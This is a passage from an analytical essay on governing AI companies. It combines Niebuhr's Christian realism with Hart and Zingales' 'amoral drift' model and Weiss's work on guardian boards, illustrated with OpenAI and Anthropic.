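Good motives are also not enough if guardians don't understand what they are guarding. Weiss distinguishes the harm decision-makers do because their interests conflict with the public's from the harm they do through incompetence. Appointing a director who owns no shares reduces the first kind of harm, but may increase the second if she knows less about the technology than the founders do. She might approve something dangerous, or block something safe that would have helped people. Weiss suggests that professional guardians might one day serve many start-ups at once and spread the cost of expertise. They would probably know more than a part-time trustee, but if they depended on fees from AI companies, they would also want those companies to hire them again.

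A drawback of balancing powers is that everyone with a veto can also block a remedy. Vetoes work well for deciding whether to release a model, since waiting is usually the safe choice. They work much less well in an emergency, such as when a company has to replace a reckless chief executive or shut down a system that is already running. A sensible design would let any one of several powers stop a release, but wouldn't require all of them to agree before anyone could deal with an accident.

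### Structure without character

Each of these checks ultimately depends on someone being willing to use it, however well it is drafted. Anthropic's trustees took 17 months to fill the seats that gave them a majority. The OpenAI Foundation has the right to demand investigators for its safety committee, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

Some of Niebuhr's theological critics thought he had neglected how people become good. The Mennonite theologian John Howard Yoder argued in the 1950s that Niebuhr had left out the church, a community whose members help one another live better, and which therefore need not be less moral than they are. If a church can do this, perhaps a company with the right culture could do something similar. But Yoder's own life counts heavily against his argument. He sexually abused many women, and for years the Mennonite institutions around him handled the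 abuse largely in private. Those institutions took character more seriously than almost any company does, and they still failed to stop a prominent member from harming people.

Valerie Saiving's criticism is more useful here. In a 1960 essay, she argued that theologians such as Niebuhr had treated pride as the basic sin because they were describing men's experience, and that many women were tempted instead to have too little self and let others decide for them. Many boards seem to face the second temptation, whether or not her contrast between men and women holds. Niebuhr discussed the wish to escape from oneself, but he wrote far more about pride, so his readers would expect guardians to seize too much power. The directors of Ben & Jerry's may have done that, if Fried and Reiter are right, but guardians who wait, defer and don't ask questions seem at least as common.

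Robin Lovin, a leading Christian realist of a later generation, offers a partial answer. *Reinhold Niebuhr and Christian Realism* (1995) separates Niebuhr's political realism, which is about power and self-interest, from his moral realism, the belief that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A company that adopted only the political realism could balance its powers well and still have nobody with a reason to use them when doing so hurt. Lovin's *Christian Realism and the New Realities* (2008) also argues that people have political responsibility in workplaces, schools and churches as well as in government. On that view, an engineer who sees a danger has a duty to act before any regulator does. Leo likewise calls for "just institutions, credible witnesses and daily fidelity" (in the Vatican text), without treating one as a substitute for the others.

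Structure can't replace character, as the objection says, but it can change how much character a decision takes. This matters because few people are heroic at work, so a check that depends on heroism will usually fail. An OpenAI employee who agreed with the board in November 2023 had to leave her name off a letter that nearly all her colleagues had signed. In a secret ballot she would have needed much less courage. Independent lawyers, protection against dismissal and a right to speak to a regulator also reduce the courage needed.

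### Is a company easier to bind than a nation?

Niebuhr wrote mainly about nations and classes, and many of his modern readers still turn to him on foreign policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) treats his work as the classic argument for humility in American statecraft. He was pessimistic about nations partly because no government stands above them. A company, by contrast, exists because a state has registered it. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being" that exists only in law. But the US Supreme Court treated the college's charter as a contract and stopped New Hampshire from rewriting it. States responded by reserving the right to change the charters they granted, and Delaware's corporate law contains such a clause.

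So the state should be able to bind a company much more tightly than anyone can bind a nation, and to some extent it can. OpenAI signed a list of promises to California and Delaware, whose officials can take it to court, whereas no foreign ministry negotiates with an official who has that power over it.

However, a company can choose which state to register in, and competition between states gives companies some of the freedom that nations have. In 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package, Tesla's shareholders voted to move its registration from Delaware to Texas. The next year Delaware, which depends heavily on registrations for revenue, made its law more favorable to controlling shareholders.

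A charter also binds only the legal entity, which the state creates, and not the engineers or what they know. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff were ready to continue their work at Microsoft within days, which is faster than citizens can leave a country. An AI company may therefore be easier to bind than a nation, while the activity people fear is harder to bind. That is a reason to regulate the activity itself, whichever company does it.

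### How decent shareholders sell out

Some economists reach a similar prediction with no theology at all. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, give the name "amoral drift" to the tendency of companies to shed their social commitments. In their model, most of the people involved can have a conscience, and the company still goes bad. Their example, in millions of dollars, compares two ways of running the same company:

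| | Profit | Harm to other people | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Dirty | 150 | 60 | 90 |

If a company is worth $150 million using a dirty method that does $60 million in harm, and $100 million using a clean method that does none, the clean method is better for society by $10 million. A shareholder who counts each dollar of harm to others as a loss of 90 cents values the dirty company at $96 million, or $150 million minus $54 million, so she chooses the clean method if asked to vote. So does anyone who counts harm at more than five-sixths of its full dollar value, because the dirty method adds $50 million in profit but does $60 million in harm.

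Then a bidder who cares only about money offers to buy every share at a price that values the company at $120 million. He announces that if he gets more than half of them, he will force out the remaining shareholders at a valuation of $110 million. Our shareholder owns 0.1%, so she gets $120,000 if she sells to him. That is more than she would have if she refused, which is $110,000 if he succeeds and shares worth $100,000 if he fails.

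Her conscience barely affects her decision, because in this model people feel responsible only for what their own choice brings about. She values her share of the harm at 90 cents on the dollar, or $54,000. If there is one chance in 1,000 that her shares decide the outcome, that concern is worth $54 to her, while selling gains her at least $10,000. Everyone else reasons the same way, so the bidder makes $30 million by turning the company dirty.

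Nobody profits from buying a dirty company and cleaning it up. A rich person with a conscience who did so would pay $150 million and end up with a clean company worth $100 million. Companies therefore drift from clean to dirty.

Hart and Zingales admit that American law has made this kind of bid difficult. Delaware's courts restrict bidders from paying low prices to shareholders who hold out, and companies use "poison pills", defences that in effect force a bidder to win a vote first. Hart and Zingales think drift continues because directors misunderstand their legal duty to shareholders.

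No bidder could have bought OpenAI or Anthropic in this way, so *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* assigns the bidder's role to employees and suppliers who are paid in shares. In its explanation, someone on a plain salary usually prefers a cautious employer, because she would lose her job if the company went bankrupt but earn little more if it did very well. Shares let her profit from the company's success, which makes her as willing to take risks as an investor. Start-ups pay in shares because they are short of cash, so the companies that most need scarce staff and computing power are also the most likely to encourage this risk-taking.

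### Why a sincere guardian gives in

Weiss calls arrangements like OpenAI's and Anthropic's "aligned structuring", meaning that a start-up divides its votes and profits in a way intended to put the public first. He writes that this is "not a defective concept, but it is a very fragile one", mainly because formal votes are only one kind of power. Venture capitalists, for example, usually invest in instalments, and a start-up that has nearly run out of money has to listen to them regardless of who sits on its board.

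He illustrates this with a guardian who wants only what is best for society. A safety feature would make a product worth 10 units more to society but less profitable. The investor threatens to close the company by cutting off its funding unless it releases the product immediately without the feature.

| Product's value to society without the feature | With the feature | What the guardian does under the threat | What the threat costs society |
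|---|---|---|---|
| –15 | –5 | Lets the company close | 0 |
| –5 | 5 | Lets the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Releases the product without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the guardian gives in without being corrupt or deceiving herself, because a product worth 5 is better than nothing. To resist every such threat, she would have to be a fanatic who preferred closing the company to any compromise, and a fanatic would deprive society of useful products.

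The example works only if she believes the threat. An investor who closes a company loses his own money too, so he may be bluffing, and a guardian with cash in the bank can risk refusing him. Anthropic, with about $248 billion after its listing, can refuse far more safely than a start-up with three months' wages left, although its computing suppliers could still do it a lot of damage.

Weiss also worries that an unusual structure could lose an ordinary start-up its funding or its recruits, although famous founders can persuade investors to accept strange terms. He cites a study that counted 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture capital investments overall. His worry is a good argument against requiring every AI start-up to have a board of guardians. It matters less for the few laboratories that could do the most harm, since those tend to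 have famous founders.

### The same prediction from different causes

Niebuhr and the economists all expect a company's good intentions to weaken as the money grows, even if nobody involved is a villain, but they disagree about why. Hart and Zingales think it happens because nobody feels responsible. They argue that if shareholders could vote on the company's policy, each would decide as if her own vote settled the matter, and a majority with strong enough consciences would keep the company clean. Niebuhr would expect the group to vote in its own interest and find a moral reason to justify it.

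The economists also give character some role. According to Altiorem's *Companies should maximize shareholder welfare not market value*, a summary of their paper, drift shrinks but doesn't disappear if shareholders judge their choices by the consequences. Drift could largely stop if they follow a rule like Kant's and do only what they could want everyone to do. A Kantian shareholder would refuse the bidder's $120,000 even though her refusal changed nothing.

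The two accounts also treat survival differently. In the economists' model, competition can improve behaviour. If falling prices cut the dirty company's profit to $30 million and left a clean one unable to cover its costs, shareholders would give up only $30 million by closing the dirty company. Any shareholder who counted the harm at more than half its cost would then vote to close it. The economists acknowledge that managers and workers may care about the company's survival above all, but leave this out of the model. Niebuhr would have started with that motive, because his main subject was a group's wish to survive and be important.

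OpenAI had no shareholders to cause drift when it first sought investors, which seems to fit Niebuhr's explanation better. This is only a rough test, because some people, including Greg Brockman, were already thinking about money. The staff revolt of 2023 is even harder to attribute to one explanation, since loyalty and share prices gave employees reason to act the same way.

Competition raises the same moral problem for both accounts. If a rival already uses a dirty method and can sell more cheaply, a company that stays clean may lose its customers without preventing any harm. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is then acceptable for the company to do the same, and leave the question open. Anthropic faced a version of this question over its promise to pause. An economist might call dropping the promise a reasonable answer to a hard problem, though Niebuhr would have pointed out that the company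 also profited from it.

### What each side would do about it

The economists trust shareholder votes most. They doubt that courts could enforce a mission statement, so they wonder whether benefit corporations will succeed. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) again argues that companies should serve shareholders' welfare, including their social concerns, rather than market value alone. At Anthropic this would change very little, because the founders' special share decides most votes. A Christian realist would also ask why people harmed by a company must depend on the consciences of those who profit from it.

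*Amoral Drift* proposes some more inventive company designs. Staff could receive more shares if the company met its safety targets and fewer if it had accidents. Somebody would have to measure safety honestly, and the chapter suggests an outside referee like Anthropic's trust. But a bonus paid after three years can't reflect a disaster that takes 20 years to appear. A company could also sell bonds that it has to repay only if it abandons its social goals. Abandoning them would then cost the company money, but few investors would buy the bonds.

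Niebuhr's own example of a power that restrained a company was the organized workers at Ford. Vatican teaching has also long supported unions, though Leo thinks they are no longer enough by themselves. But Ford's workers did not own the company, and a union of AI researchers with millions of dollars in shares might bargain for faster growth rather than restraint. The low-paid people who label data and screen disturbing material, whom Leo also describes, are much closer to the workers Niebuhr had in mind, but they have far less power over the companies than the researchers do.

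The economists are divided on regulation. Hart and Zingales doubt that the political process is efficient, and regard action by companies as a reasonable substitute where politics is stuck. The chapter concludes that citizens who believe AI is seriously dangerous should not leave the problem to private arrangements. Leo agrees, and wants politics to be able to slow things down. Niebuhr's theory supports the same conclusion, provided that the regulator has its own experts and that somebody can challenge it.

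Liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it does, fits both views. It gives injured people some power over the company, and it reduces the financial incentive to drift. If the dirty company always had to pay the $60 million, it would earn $90 million, less than the clean one, and no bidder would want to convert the clean company. If it expected to escape payment half the time, it would still earn $120 million on average, so conversion would be profitable. The chance of having to pay must exceed five-sixths to make conversion unprofitable. Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because the damages can exceed everything the company owns and the dead can't be compensated.

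Public ownership would remove the private shareholders. Niebuhr ran for Congress as a Socialist in the early 1930s, but by the time he wrote *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* he was much more wary of it, because a state that owns industry holds both political and economic power. The Pentagon dispute shows why that matters for AI. Anthropic could refuse to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans because the government did not own the company.
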